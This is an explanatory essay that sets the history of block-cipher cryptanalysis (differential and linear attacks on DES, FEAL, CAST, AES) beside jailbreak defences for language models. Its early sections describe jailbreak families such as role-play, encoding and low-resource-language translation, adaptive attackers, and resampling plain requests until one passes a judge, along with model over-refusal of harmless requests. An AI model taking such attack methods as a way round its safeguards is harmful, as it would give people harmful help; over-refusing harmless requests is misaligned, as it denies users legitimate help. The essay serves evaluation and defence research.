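# Do jailbreak defences tuned to known attacks hold against new wordings? A warning from cipher design

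## What is being compared when a cipher is set beside a model trained to refuse?

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble a short block of data, which anyone with the same key can unscramble. Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. The two have almost nothing in common in how they work, but both have to withstand deliberate attacks, and their builders mostly test them against attacks they already know. In *Recent Developments in the Design of Conventional Cryptographic Algorithms*, Preneel, Rijmen and Bosselaers (1998) warned that a cipher proven to resist one or two important attacks may still fall to a different one. Developers train language models to refuse catalogued jailbreaks, which are inputs that draw out harmful help despite refusal training. The question is whether those models also refuse harmful requests in wordings not yet catalogued.

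The warning came from three people at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven in Belgium who both designed and attacked ciphers. One of them, Vincent Rijmen, designed the cipher Rijndael with Joan Daemen. In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose Rijndael as its Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

### Inside a block cipher

NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, with the key selecting one member of the family. A permutation pairs each possible input block with a different output block, so decryption is always possible. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government issued in 1977, works on 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. AES works on 128-bit blocks with a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

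There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible DES blocks, too many to list in a table, so designers build the permutation by repeating a simple step made of small parts. Claude Shannon proposed the underlying method, which alternates nonlinear substitutions with mixing. Each pass through the step is called a round. DES has 16 rounds, and AES has 10, 12 or 14, depending on the key length. Every round also combines the data with a round key, a string of bits derived from the main key.

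The substitutions come from S-boxes, small lookup tables that in DES each take in six bits and give out four. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) gives the example of the input 011011. The two outer bits (01) pick row 1 of the table and the four middle bits (1101) pick column 13, where the entry is 5, so the output is 0101. The cipher's strength depends on these tables, because without them every step in DES would be linear, and an attacker with enough input-output pairs could find the key by solving simultaneous equations.

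Each S-box acts on only a few bits, so the round also needs a mixing step that carries the output of one S-box to several others in the next round. DES does this by reordering bits. After enough rounds, a change to a single input bit has spread through the whole block.

DES arranges all this in a layout named after Horst Feistel of IBM. The cipher splits the block into a left half $L$ and a right half $R$, and a round with round key $K$ turns them into

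$$L' = R, \qquad R' = L \oplus f(R, K).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each round changes only the old left half of the block and moves the old right half across unchanged. The function $f$ expands the 32 bits of $R$ to 48, XORs them with the round key, feeds six bits to each of eight S-boxes, and reorders the 32 bits that come out. Because $L'$ is the old $R$, anyone with the key can undo the round without inverting $f$, by recomputing $f(R, K)$ and XORing it with the new right half to recover the old left half. AES doesn't split the block into halves, and it applies its S-box to every byte in every round.

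### What cryptographers count as a break

The design of DES was public. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the cipher, one of the original criteria was that security should depend only on the secrecy of the key. Cryptanalysts therefore assume that an attacker knows every table and every round, and they classify attacks by what else the attacker has. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has seen some inputs and their outputs. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the inputs and then sees the outputs, which is a considerable advantage because the attacker can search for inputs that expose a weakness.

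An attacker can in principle break any block cipher by trying keys until one fits a few known pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. DES has 2<sup>56</sup> keys, so the search takes 2<sup>55</sup> trials on average. In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key this way in about five months. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for about $130,000 that needed an average of 4.5 days. These searches showed that the key was too short but did not reveal any weakness in the rounds.

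Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, calls a cipher broken once somebody finds a weakness that takes less work to exploit than brute force (trying every key). An attack that needs 2<sup>110</sup> encryptions therefore breaks a cipher with 2<sup>128</sup> keys, although nobody could carry out either the attack or the brute-force search. By this standard, DES was broken by an attack that Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, describe as the first published one with a complexity below 2<sup>55</sup> on all 16 rounds. Preneel and colleagues considered that attack unrealistic in practice because it needs so many chosen plaintexts.

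Schneier points out that most breaks begin on versions of a cipher with fewer rounds and reach the full cipher later, sometimes after years. A theoretical break is therefore an early warning. Language models have no agreed equivalent of a theoretical break, and when a jailbreak succeeds, somebody usually already has the harmful answer.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training, a language model predicts text and has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add that tendency later, usually by combining several methods.

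The plainest is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to each next token of the target. To teach refusal, developers mix ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts whose target answer is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a mixture with about 5% refusals is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The model evidently generalises a long way from a few examples. Nothing in the formula specifies where that generalisation stops.

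Reinforcement learning from preferences uses comparisons instead. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. If the raters prefer refusals to harmful help, the language model becomes more likely to refuse. Some variants, known as preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

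In adversarial training, developers collect prompts that got past the model, or generate new ones, attach refusals to them, and train the model again. A patch, meaning a change made in response to one known jailbreak, often takes this form. Some researchers apply the attack to the model's internals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that disables the internal features on which refusal has so far depended and trains the model to refuse without them, using 5,000 harmful prompts.

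In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models with supervised fine-tuning, with fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and with preference optimization. The training method changed how the models computed refusal internally. No method met all three of the researchers' goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

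Training a model to refuse can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a stuck process on a computer. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmful training prompts, because the model also learns to associate their harmless parts with refusing. The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) addresses the same problem with reinforcement learning. Over-refusal matters for any claim about robustness because a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless.

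A guardrail model is a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs, outputs, or both. Developers can retrain it without changing the language model, and it can block a harmful answer that the language model would have given. Some published tests cover trained refusal and others cover guardrails, and a weakness in one may not exist in the other.

### How to count a successful attack

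Researchers usually sort jailbreaks into attack families, which each share one technique, such as role-play or encoding. They then report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts goals reached rather than successful attacks, so it rises when the attacker gets more tries at each goal. It also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful.

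An invented example shows how much a jailbreak's measured success depends on how successes are counted. A tester tries a jailbreak five times on each of 20 harmful requests, which gives 100 answers. A lenient judge counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. It counts 18 successes across 10 requests, and 4 of the 18 came on a first attempt. A strict judge counts an answer as a success only if it would help with the request. It counts 5 successes across 3 requests, and 1 of the 5 came on a first attempt.

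| Judge | First attempt only | Average over all attempts | Any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 of 20 (20%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Strict | 1 of 20 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The same 100 answers give a success rate of anything from 5% to 50%, depending on the counting method. All of these methods are in use. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives separate formulas for the average and for success in any of N attempts, and warns that mixing them makes comparisons unfair.

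Real measurements differ even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, a search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150. A language model told to check for specific and convincing answers counted 4. When the researchers read the selected answers from one of the three models, 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help.

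If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$, that is about 60% after 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the newer method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the older one had only one. They also gave Llama 2, an older open model, plain requests with no jailbreak, repeating each 50 times at a setting that makes the model's answers unusually random. At least one answer passed the judge for 83% of the requests. Repeating plain requests is perhaps the closest thing the field has to trying every key of a cipher. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who counts a new jailbreak as successful if any of $K$ attempts works show that it beats simply repeating the request.

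Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all requests, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues show that on a second model with the same true rate, the measured rate can be 46% even if the judge is equally accurate overall, because its errors are divided differently between successes and failures. The requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities in one widely cited benchmark and concluded that only one clearly broke the policy.

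Small differences between published success rates therefore mean little. A large drop after a change of defence is stronger evidence, provided the same researchers used the same requests, judge and number of attempts before and after the change.

### What makes an attack new

Whether a defence holds against "new" attacks depends on what is new about them, and researchers use the word for at least three different situations. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse a few hundred role-play jailbreaks, in which the user presents a harmful request as part of a story.

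A new wording within a known family uses the same technique with a different story and request. This is the easiest kind of new wording to defend against, but it is not trivial, because a family can contain many versions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how success varies among the versions of a single family while everything else in the test stays fixed, and concludes that one figure per family is incomplete. A model might refuse the versions in its training set and still comply with others that differ only in detail.

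A new family of attacks uses a technique that the training did not cover. If the developer in the example had trained only against role-play, an encoded request would belong to a new family. The line between a new family and a new wording is partly a matter of convention, because someone has to decide which techniques count as the same. If a family is defined broadly enough, almost any success against new families can be reclassified as a success against new wordings.

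An attack can also be built against a particular defence, by an adaptive attacker who knows how the defence works and adjusts the attack until it gets through. The technique may be old, but the attacker has newly fitted it to this defence. A defence can therefore do well against unfamiliar families of attack devised for other models and still fail against someone who has studied it.

Cipher designers make similar distinctions. Preneel and colleagues mention improved versions of attacks that a designer has tried to block, which are rather like new wordings, and separately the possibility of other attacks, which are more like new families. The adaptive attacker needs no special mention in their field because the design is public and cryptanalysts work on that particular cipher. A fixed list of jailbreak prompts is therefore an easier test than a published cipher ordinarily faces.

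## How does differential cryptanalysis work, and how did designers answer it?

Differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir first presented in 1990, is a chosen-plaintext attack on block ciphers. The attacker obtains the encryptions of pairs of blocks that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the results differ. With enough pairs, the attacker can use these differences to recover part of the key. Designers have built most block ciphers since the early 1990s with this attack in mind.

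### Why the key drops out

An attacker who tries to follow one block through a cipher gets stuck almost at once, because the cipher XORs an unknown round key into the data before the first S-box. Two blocks are easier to follow than one. If the blocks are $X$ and $X^*$, their difference is $X \oplus X^*$, and the cipher XORs the same round key $K$ into both:

$$(X \oplus K) \oplus (X^* \oplus K) = X \oplus X^*.$$

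The key appears twice in the difference and cancels, so the attacker knows exactly how the two values entering the S-box differ without knowing either value. The mixing step is linear, so anyone can work out in advance how it changes a difference.

That leaves the S-boxes, where the same input difference can lead to several output differences, depending on the actual inputs. Some of those output differences are much more common than others.

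### One row of a difference table

In *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis*, Heys demonstrates the attack on a toy cipher with 16-bit blocks and four rounds. Each round XORs the block with a round key, splits it into four groups of four bits, passes each group through the same S-box, and reorders the bits. The last round replaces the reordering with a final key XOR. The S-box comes from the first row of the first DES S-box.

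Take the input difference 1011. The S-box's 16 possible inputs form eight pairs that differ in this way:

| The two inputs | Their outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 and 1011 | 1110 and 1100 | 0010 |
| 0001 and 1010 | 0100 and 0110 | 0010 |
| 0010 and 1001 | 1101 and 1010 | 0111 |
| 0011 and 1000 | 0001 and 0011 | 0010 |
| 0100 and 1111 | 0010 and 0111 | 0101 |
| 0101 and 1110 | 1111 and 0000 | 1111 |
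| 0110 and 1101 | 1011 and 1001 | 0010 |
| 0111 and 1100 | 1000 and 0101 | 1101 |

Either input of a pair can come first, so each pair counts as two cases out of 16. Adding up the cases gives one row of the S-box's difference table:

| Output difference | 0010 | 0101 | 0111 | 1101 | 1111 | The other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases out of 16 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

So an attacker who feeds in two values that differ by 1011 can predict the output difference 0010 and be right half the time. For the input difference to be no help in predicting the output difference, each of the 16 output differences would have to occur exactly once. This is impossible because swapping the two inputs leaves both differences unchanged, so every count in the table is even. Designers can only try to keep the largest count small.

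### A trail through three rounds

The attacker now links S-box differences from round to round. A differential trail (called a characteristic in older papers) specifies the difference at every step. An S-box is active in a trail if its two inputs differ. Inactive S-boxes don't lower the trail's probability, because equal inputs always give equal outputs.

Heys starts with two plaintexts that differ by 1011 at the second S-box and agree everywhere else. In round 1, that S-box turns 1011 into 0010 with probability 8/16. The reordering carries the one changed bit to the third S-box of round 2, where it arrives as 0100, and this S-box turns 0100 into 0110 with probability 6/16. The two changed bits then go to separate S-boxes in round 3. Each receives the difference 0010 and turns it into 0101 with probability 6/16. Multiplying the four probabilities gives

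$$\frac{8}{16} \times \frac{6}{16} \times \left(\frac{6}{16}\right)^2 = \frac{27}{1024} \approx 0.026.$$

In an ideal 16-bit cipher, any particular output difference would appear about once in 65,536 pairs. This one appears about once in 38, making it roughly 1,700 times as likely. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the S-boxes are independent, which is not strictly true, but Heys notes that the estimate has proved reasonably accurate for many ciphers.

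### Testing guesses of the last round key

The trail predicts that the difference entering round 4 is 0110 at the second and fourth S-boxes and zero at the other two. The attacker cannot see this difference directly, because the cipher still applies the last S-boxes and the final round key before it outputs the ciphertext. But only eight bits of that key affect the two active S-boxes, so the attacker has only 256 possibilities to try.

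For each guess at the key bits, the attacker takes a pair of ciphertexts, removes the guessed bits, runs the two S-boxes backwards and checks whether the predicted difference appears. With the right guess, it appears whenever the pair has followed the trail. A wrong guess scrambles the data again, so the difference should appear only rarely. After many pairs, the guess with the most matches is probably correct. The attacker can also save work by discarding any pair whose ciphertexts differ at the first or third S-box, since such a pair cannot have followed the trail.

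Heys ran the attack with 5,000 pairs. The correct key guess matched in 2.44% of them, close to the predicted 2.64%. Of the wrong guesses in the published extract of the results, the best matched in 1.36% and many never matched. Correct and wrong guesses were less clearly separated than the theory suggests, because decrypting with a wrong key does not produce perfectly random differences.

An attack usually requires a small multiple of $1/p$ pairs, where $p$ is the probability of the trail. Each additional active S-box lowers $p$ and so raises the number of pairs required. A designer can therefore make the attack harder by choosing S-boxes with smaller biases, forcing more of them to be active, or adding rounds.

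### FEAL and the limits of adding rounds

The Japanese telephone company NTT relied on extra rounds in its cipher FEAL. FEAL was meant to run quickly on cheap eight-bit processors, so it had no lookup tables and got its nonlinearity from adding bytes. Flipping the top bit of one byte in a sum always changes the same single bit of the result, and flipping the top bits of both bytes leaves the result unchanged. Some differences therefore pass through FEAL's round function with certainty.

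The first version, FEAL-4, had four rounds. Bert den Boer broke it in 1988 with between 100 and 10,000 chosen plaintexts, and in 1990 Murphy reduced the number to twenty in *The Cryptanalysis of FEAL-4 with Twenty Chosen Plaintexts*. By then NTT had doubled the rounds to eight without changing the round function.

Biham and Shamir (1991), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of Feal and N-Hash*, broke the eight-round version too. They found a six-round trail with probability 1/128. With 1,000 pairs, their program recovered the key more than 95% of the time, in under two minutes on a personal computer. In a later book, they reduced the number of chosen plaintexts needed to about 128. NTT responded with FEAL-N, which could have any even number of rounds, and FEAL-NX, which also lengthened the key from 64 to 128 bits.

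Neither adding rounds nor lengthening the key removed the weakness. Biham and Shamir had a trail that repeats indefinitely and whose probability falls by only a factor of four per round, which was enough to beat exhaustive search on versions with up to 31 rounds. The longer key of FEAL-NX made no difference, because the attack recovers the round keys directly, without the main key. Extra rounds did make the attack much harder, raising the number of chosen plaintexts it needed from about 2<sup>29</sup> for 16 rounds to 2<sup>63</sup> for 31, which was more than anyone could collect. But the extra rounds also slowed the cipher, and NTT had created FEAL to be fast.

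### The attack on DES

DES resisted much better, although versions with fewer rounds were weak. Biham and Shamir broke six-round DES in less than 0.3 seconds with 240 ciphertexts, and eight-round DES in under two minutes with about 2<sup>14</sup>. Their early attacks beat exhaustive search on up to 15 rounds but not on the full 16.

Their best trail exploits the Feistel layout, in which each round feeds only half of the block into the S-boxes. The two plaintexts differ only in the half that the first round leaves out of its S-boxes, so that round costs nothing. In the next round the difference reaches three neighbouring S-boxes. With probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1/234, all three give equal outputs for the two blocks despite their different inputs. When that happens, the original difference returns and the two-round pattern can start again. Thirteen rounds contain six of the costly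 rounds, so the trail has probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{234}\right)^6 \approx 2^{-47.2}.$$

One more round with a probability below 1 would lower the trail's probability to about 2<sup>-55.1</sup>, and the attack would be slower than searching for the key. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, found a way to add a round without lowering the probability. They encrypt plaintexts in batches that cover every difference the three S-boxes could produce in round 1. Some pairs in each batch are then certain to enter round 2 with the difference that the trail requires. The 13-round trail covers rounds 2 to 14, and the attacker analyses the last two rounds using the ciphertexts.

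The full attack uses about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen plaintexts, or roughly 140 trillion, which add up to more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. A quick check discards more than 99.9% of the ciphertexts. Analysing the remaining 2<sup>36</sup> or so takes as much work as 2<sup>37</sup> encryptions. With this much data, the chance of finding the key is only a little better than even. Comparing 2<sup>47</sup> with the 2<sup>55</sup> trials of an exhaustive search makes the attack look better than it is, because an attacker can try keys on any computer, but only a machine that holds the secret key can encrypt the chosen plaintexts.

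### What IBM had known since 1974

Shortly before Biham and Shamir sent their book to the publisher, Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the DES S-boxes at IBM, told them that his team had already known about the attack. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) wrote that the team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974, called it the "T attack", and designed DES to withstand it. After discussions with the US National Security Agency, IBM kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Many outsiders took the secrecy as a sign that DES contained a hidden weakness.

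Several of the criteria make sense only as protection against differential cryptanalysis. If two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. No output difference may occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs that share an input difference, which limits each active S-box to a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the toy cipher's S-box. The reordering of bits sends the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes in the next round, since two of the bits each feed two neighbouring S-boxes. Together, these rules ensure that a trail activates at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average, with one exception.

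The exception is a trail that activates three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in between. The team recognised this as the attacker's best option and added a rule to make it as unlikely as possible, in part by choosing the order of the S-boxes. The lowest probability they reached was 35/8192, or about 1/234. This trail was the best that Biham and Shamir found, and their attack uses it. IBM had identified and weakened it well over a decade earlier.

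Coppersmith was defending his own work, and he acknowledges having strong opinions about it. But anyone can check the criteria against the published S-boxes, and Biham and Shamir's book contains independent evidence. When they rearranged the eight S-boxes without changing their contents, one order reduced the number of chosen plaintexts needed to break all 16 rounds to about 2<sup>38</sup>. Random S-boxes made the cipher very easy to break, and changing a single entry in one table could weaken it. DES probably did not end up stronger than these variants by luck.

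The hardening of DES therefore worked against the attack it was designed for, though linear cryptanalysis soon provided an attack that needed less data. Coppersmith declined to answer when Biham and Shamir asked whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that the IBM team had known.

### The wide trail strategy

IBM's designers had argued case by case about which S-boxes a trail could activate. Once the attack was public, designers wanted a general guarantee. In *The Rijndael Block Cipher*, the proposal that became AES, Daemen and Rijmen (1999) give a short proof of one.

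Their approach, the wide trail strategy, combines a good S-box with a mixing step that prevents trails from staying narrow. The AES S-box takes one byte as input, and for any nonzero input difference, the most common output difference occurs in 4 of 256 cases, a probability of 2<sup>-6</sup>. The cipher arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four square. After the S-boxes, the ShiftRow step moves the four bytes of each column into four different columns. MixColumn then combines the four bytes within each column.

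The designers chose MixColumn so that, in any column where the two blocks differ, the differing bytes before and after the step total at least 5. One differing byte in the input always produces four in the output, and two produce at least three. No mixing of four bytes can guarantee a higher total, since a single differing byte can spread to four at most.

The proof covers four rounds. $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ are the MixColumn steps in the first three rounds, and a column is "active" if the two blocks differ anywhere in it.

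1. At least one column is active in $M_2$. Suppose it has $s$ differing bytes before the step and $t$ after it, so that $s + t \geq 5$.
2. ShiftRow brought those $s$ bytes together from $s$ different columns, so at least $s$ columns were active in $M_1$. In the next round it sends the $t$ bytes to $t$ different columns, so at least $t$ columns are active in $M_3$. Together, $M_1$ and $M_3$ have at least five active columns.
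3. Each active column in $M_1$ has at least five differing bytes, counting both sides of the step. Those before it came out of active S-boxes in round 1, and those after it go into active S-boxes in round 2. The same holds for $M_3$ and the S-boxes of rounds 3 and 4.

Five columns with five active S-boxes each make 25. Since every active S-box contributes a factor of at most 2<sup>-6</sup>, the probability of any four-round trail is at most

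$$(2^{-6})^{25} = 2^{-150}.$$

There are 2<sup>127</sup> pairs of 128-bit blocks with any given difference. Even an attacker who encrypted all of them would have only about a 2<sup>-23</sup> chance, or one in eight million, of finding a pair that follows the trail.

| Cipher | Trail | Probability | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAL | Biham and Shamir's repeating trail | 1/4 for each round | 2<sup>-2</sup> |
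| DES | Biham and Shamir's 13-round trail | 2<sup>-47.2</sup> | about 2<sup>-3.6</sup> |
| AES | Any four-round trail | at most 2<sup>-150</sup> | at most 2<sup>-37.5</sup> |

The comparison slightly favours AES because its blocks are twice as long and each round processes the whole block, but most of the improvement comes from the mixing. In *The Wide Trail Design Strategy*, Daemen and Rijmen explain that they deliberately put resources into mixing instead of larger S-boxes. An S-box picked at random would typically have a largest probability between 2<sup>-5</sup> and 2<sup>-4</sup>. In the AES proposal, they judged that even with an average S-box of this kind, the cipher would probably resist differential cryptanalysis over the full number of rounds.

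### What the bound leaves out

The figure of 2<sup>-150</sup> applies to a single trail. An attacker usually cares only about the input and output differences, and many trails can connect the same pair, so their probabilities add up. Heys therefore warns that a proof of immunity would have to bound the total probability for every such pair, which is harder than bounding each trail.

Daemen and Rijmen point out that, for any given key, some differences must pass through the cipher with a relatively high probability, because every input difference has to produce some output difference. If no single trail is likely, such a high probability can only come from many unlikely trails that happen to coincide for that key, and an attacker would find it practically impossible to predict which differences to use. They call keeping every trail unlikely a sound design strategy but add that it "doesn't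 result in a proof of security". In some ciphers, trails cluster more than chance would suggest, and when Daemen and Rijmen wrote, it was not known whether this happened in ciphers built like AES.

The bound is also an average over keys. In *Plateau Characteristics*, Daemen and Rijmen (2007) showed that a trail's probability for a single key can be far from that average. With a fixed key, the number of pairs that follow a trail is a whole number, so the trail's probability is either zero or at least 2<sup>-127</sup>, and never 2<sup>-150</sup>. A typical four-round trail has no pairs for almost every key and at least one pair for a tiny fraction of keys.

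The effect is easier to measure over two rounds of AES, where the best trail has an average probability of 4/2<sup>32</sup>. Adding up all the trails between the same two differences gives at most 13.25/2<sup>32</sup>. But for nearly every key, some individual trail reaches 32/2<sup>32</sup>, eight times the best average for a single trail. This undermined the common assumption that a trail behaves in roughly the same way under every key, though it did not produce an attack on AES.

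The largest omission is any attack that does not follow a single trail. Truncated differentials, for example, track which bytes differ but ignore the exact differences, so Daemen and Rijmen had to examine them separately. They also examined the Square attack, named after one of their earlier ciphers. It uses sets of 256 plaintexts that take every possible value in one byte and are identical in all the others. After three rounds, the 256 values at each byte position XOR to zero whichever S-box the cipher uses, which lets an attacker test guesses of the key.

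Four rounds of AES satisfy the 2<sup>-150</sup> bound, but the Square attack breaks four, five and six rounds faster than exhaustive search. The designers therefore based the number of rounds on the best attack they knew of, which could break six, rather than on the bound. They added four more as a security margin, which gave ten rounds for AES with a 128-bit key.

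## What did Rijmen and Preneel warn, and has the record borne them out?

The warning appears in a few sentences of a 1998 survey by Preneel, Rijmen and Bosselaers, which Springer published in *State of the Art in Applied Cryptography*. They compared the design and speed of about twenty ciphers and hash functions and did not discuss AI. In their section on security, they described cipher design as largely trial and error, in which designers publish a cipher and cryptanalysts try to break it.

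By then, several designers had proved that their ciphers resisted differential cryptanalysis, linear cryptanalysis or both. Preneel and colleagues called provable security "one of the most misused terms in cryptography". They wrote that proving resistance to one or two important attacks does not make a cipher secure, because other attacks might exist. They also called such proofs "certainly a first step in the right direction".

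Rijmen and Preneel also warned that a designer who modifies a cipher to avoid an attack may find that an improved version of the attack still works. Known techniques allow a quick and useful check of a cipher that closely resembles an older one. The check becomes less useful as ciphers become more innovative, because cryptanalysts have to develop new techniques for them.

A secure cipher is not necessarily hard to design. Preneel and colleagues described how to build one by combining a nonlinear operation with simple mixing, deriving the round keys in a complicated way, and using 32 or even 64 rounds. Such a cipher would be very difficult to break but slow. The warning matters most for fast ciphers, because their designers have an incentive to leave out any round that isn't needed to stop the known attacks.

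### CAST and the outputs that never occur

A year before the survey appeared, two of its authors published an example of their own. In *On Weaknesses of Non-surjective Round Functions*, Rijmen, Preneel and De Win (1997) presented a new attack on Feistel ciphers and applied it to the CAST family. CAST's designers had chosen unusually large S-boxes to resist differential and linear attacks. Each S-box takes 8 bits in and puts 32 out, compared with 6 and 4 in DES. The round function sends each of its four input bytes through its own S-box and XORs the results.

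A function is surjective if it can produce every possible output. The DES round function is surjective, but nothing guarantees this for CAST, where the S-box outputs overlap. If 2<sup>32</sup> inputs fall on 2<sup>32</sup> possible outputs as though at random, the share of outputs that never occur is

$$\left(1 - 2^{-32}\right)^{2^{32}} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

The CAST round function can produce only about 63% of the possible output values, and an attacker can use the missing ones to rule out wrong guesses of the key.

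To see how, call the two halves of the plaintext $X_0$ and $X_1$, and let each round produce a new half, $X_{i+1} = X_{i-1} \oplus f(X_i, K_i)$. After six rounds, the ciphertext consists of $X_6$ and $X_7$, and

$$X_6 = X_0 \oplus f(X_1, K_1) \oplus f(X_3, K_3) \oplus f(X_5, K_5).$$

The attacker knows the plaintext and the ciphertext. Guessing $K_1$ gives the first $f$ term. Guessing $K_6$ gives $X_5$, and guessing $K_5$ then gives the last $f$ term. The attacker can then work out the only remaining term, $f(X_3, K_3)$, from the equation without knowing $X_3$ or $K_3$. Correct guesses always give a value that the round function can produce, while wrong guesses give a roughly random value, which about 37% of the time is one the round function never produces.

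Suppose the three guessed round keys contain 48 unknown bits. After $n$ known plaintexts, the expected number of wrong guesses remaining is about $2^{48} \times 0.632^n$, which falls below one at 73 plaintexts and below 0.01 at 83. Rijmen and colleagues needed fewer than a hundred known plaintexts to break six rounds, whereas an earlier estimate for a linear attack was at least $2^{18}$, or about 260,000. The careful design of the S-boxes gave no protection, because the attack depends only on which outputs are possible.

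The basic attack stops at six rounds, since every further round adds more key bits to guess. Some outputs occur more often than others, and Rijmen and colleagues used this to extend the attack. They concluded that a Feistel cipher with six to eight rounds needs a round function that is surjective and sufficiently uniform. The version of CAST in the 1998 survey had 16 rounds, so they had found a flaw in a component and not a break of that cipher.

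### Linear cryptanalysis of DES

DES is the best-known case of a cipher that was hardened against one attack but proved more vulnerable to another. Mitsuru Matsui published the second attack, linear cryptanalysis, in 1993. It uses XOR relations between input, output and key bits that hold slightly more or less than half the time.

The toy S-box that Heys used to demonstrate differential cryptanalysis has such a relation. For 12 of its 16 inputs, the XOR of the second and third input bits equals the XOR of the first, third and fourth output bits. In a good S-box, a relation like this would hold for about 8 inputs. XORing a round key into the input either leaves the count at 12 or changes it to 4, so the bias is equally large whatever the key is.

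The usual measure of the bias is the correlation $c = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the relation holds. Here $p$ is 3/4 and $c$ is 1/2. An attacker links relations from round to round, as in a differential trail, and the correlations multiply. Detecting a final correlation of $c$ takes on the order of $1/c^2$ known plaintexts. The attacker only has to count how often the relation holds, so they do not need to choose the plaintexts.

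In *Cryptanalytic Progress*, Kelsey, Ferguson and colleagues list the attacks on DES in order. Differential cryptanalysis needs 2<sup>47</sup> chosen plaintexts. Linear cryptanalysis needs 2<sup>43</sup> known plaintexts, a sixteenth as many, and known plaintexts are much easier to obtain than chosen ones. IBM's protection against differential cryptanalysis did not extend equally to linear cryptanalysis.

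In practice this changed little. Kelsey and colleagues noted that trying every key was still the only practical way to break DES.

The history of DES also bears out the warning about improved versions of old attacks. In 1987 Donald Davies described an attack with a complexity of 2<sup>56.6</sup>, slightly worse than trying all the keys. Seven years later, Biham and Alex Biryukov improved it to 2<sup>52</sup> known plaintexts. Differential cryptanalysis improved as well. Biham and Shamir had used 240 ciphertexts to break six-round DES. In *Partial and Higher Order Differentials and Applications to the DES*, Knudsen (1995) needed 46 chosen plaintexts, using an attack that predicts only part of each difference.

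### The redesign of LOKI

LOKI, a proposed alternative to DES from 1990, had weaknesses that led its designers to publish a revised version, LOKI91. In *Cryptanalysis of LOKI 91*, Knudsen proved that no 13-round differential trail in the revised cipher has a probability above 2<sup>-63</sup>, which is too low for a successful attack on a cipher with 64-bit blocks. He added that a bound on single trails did not prove resistance.

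He did find a weakness in how the cipher derives its round keys. LOKI91 splits its 64-bit key into two halves and makes the 16 round keys by rotating and swapping them. This is so regular that every key has a partner with which it shares 14 of its 16 round keys, so an attacker who tests one key can test its partner with very little extra work. LOKI91 also shares a property with DES: flipping every bit of the key and the plaintext flips every bit of the ciphertext. Together, the two properties let an attacker rule out four keys with roughly the work of one encryption. This shrinks the search by almost a factor of four, but requires 2<sup>33</sup> + 2 chosen plaintexts.

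Knudsen himself called this a weak attack, since about 2<sup>62</sup> trials were still far too many to carry out. LOKI91 is only modest evidence for the warning, because the redesign achieved its main aim and the new attack reduced the attacker's work by a factor of four.

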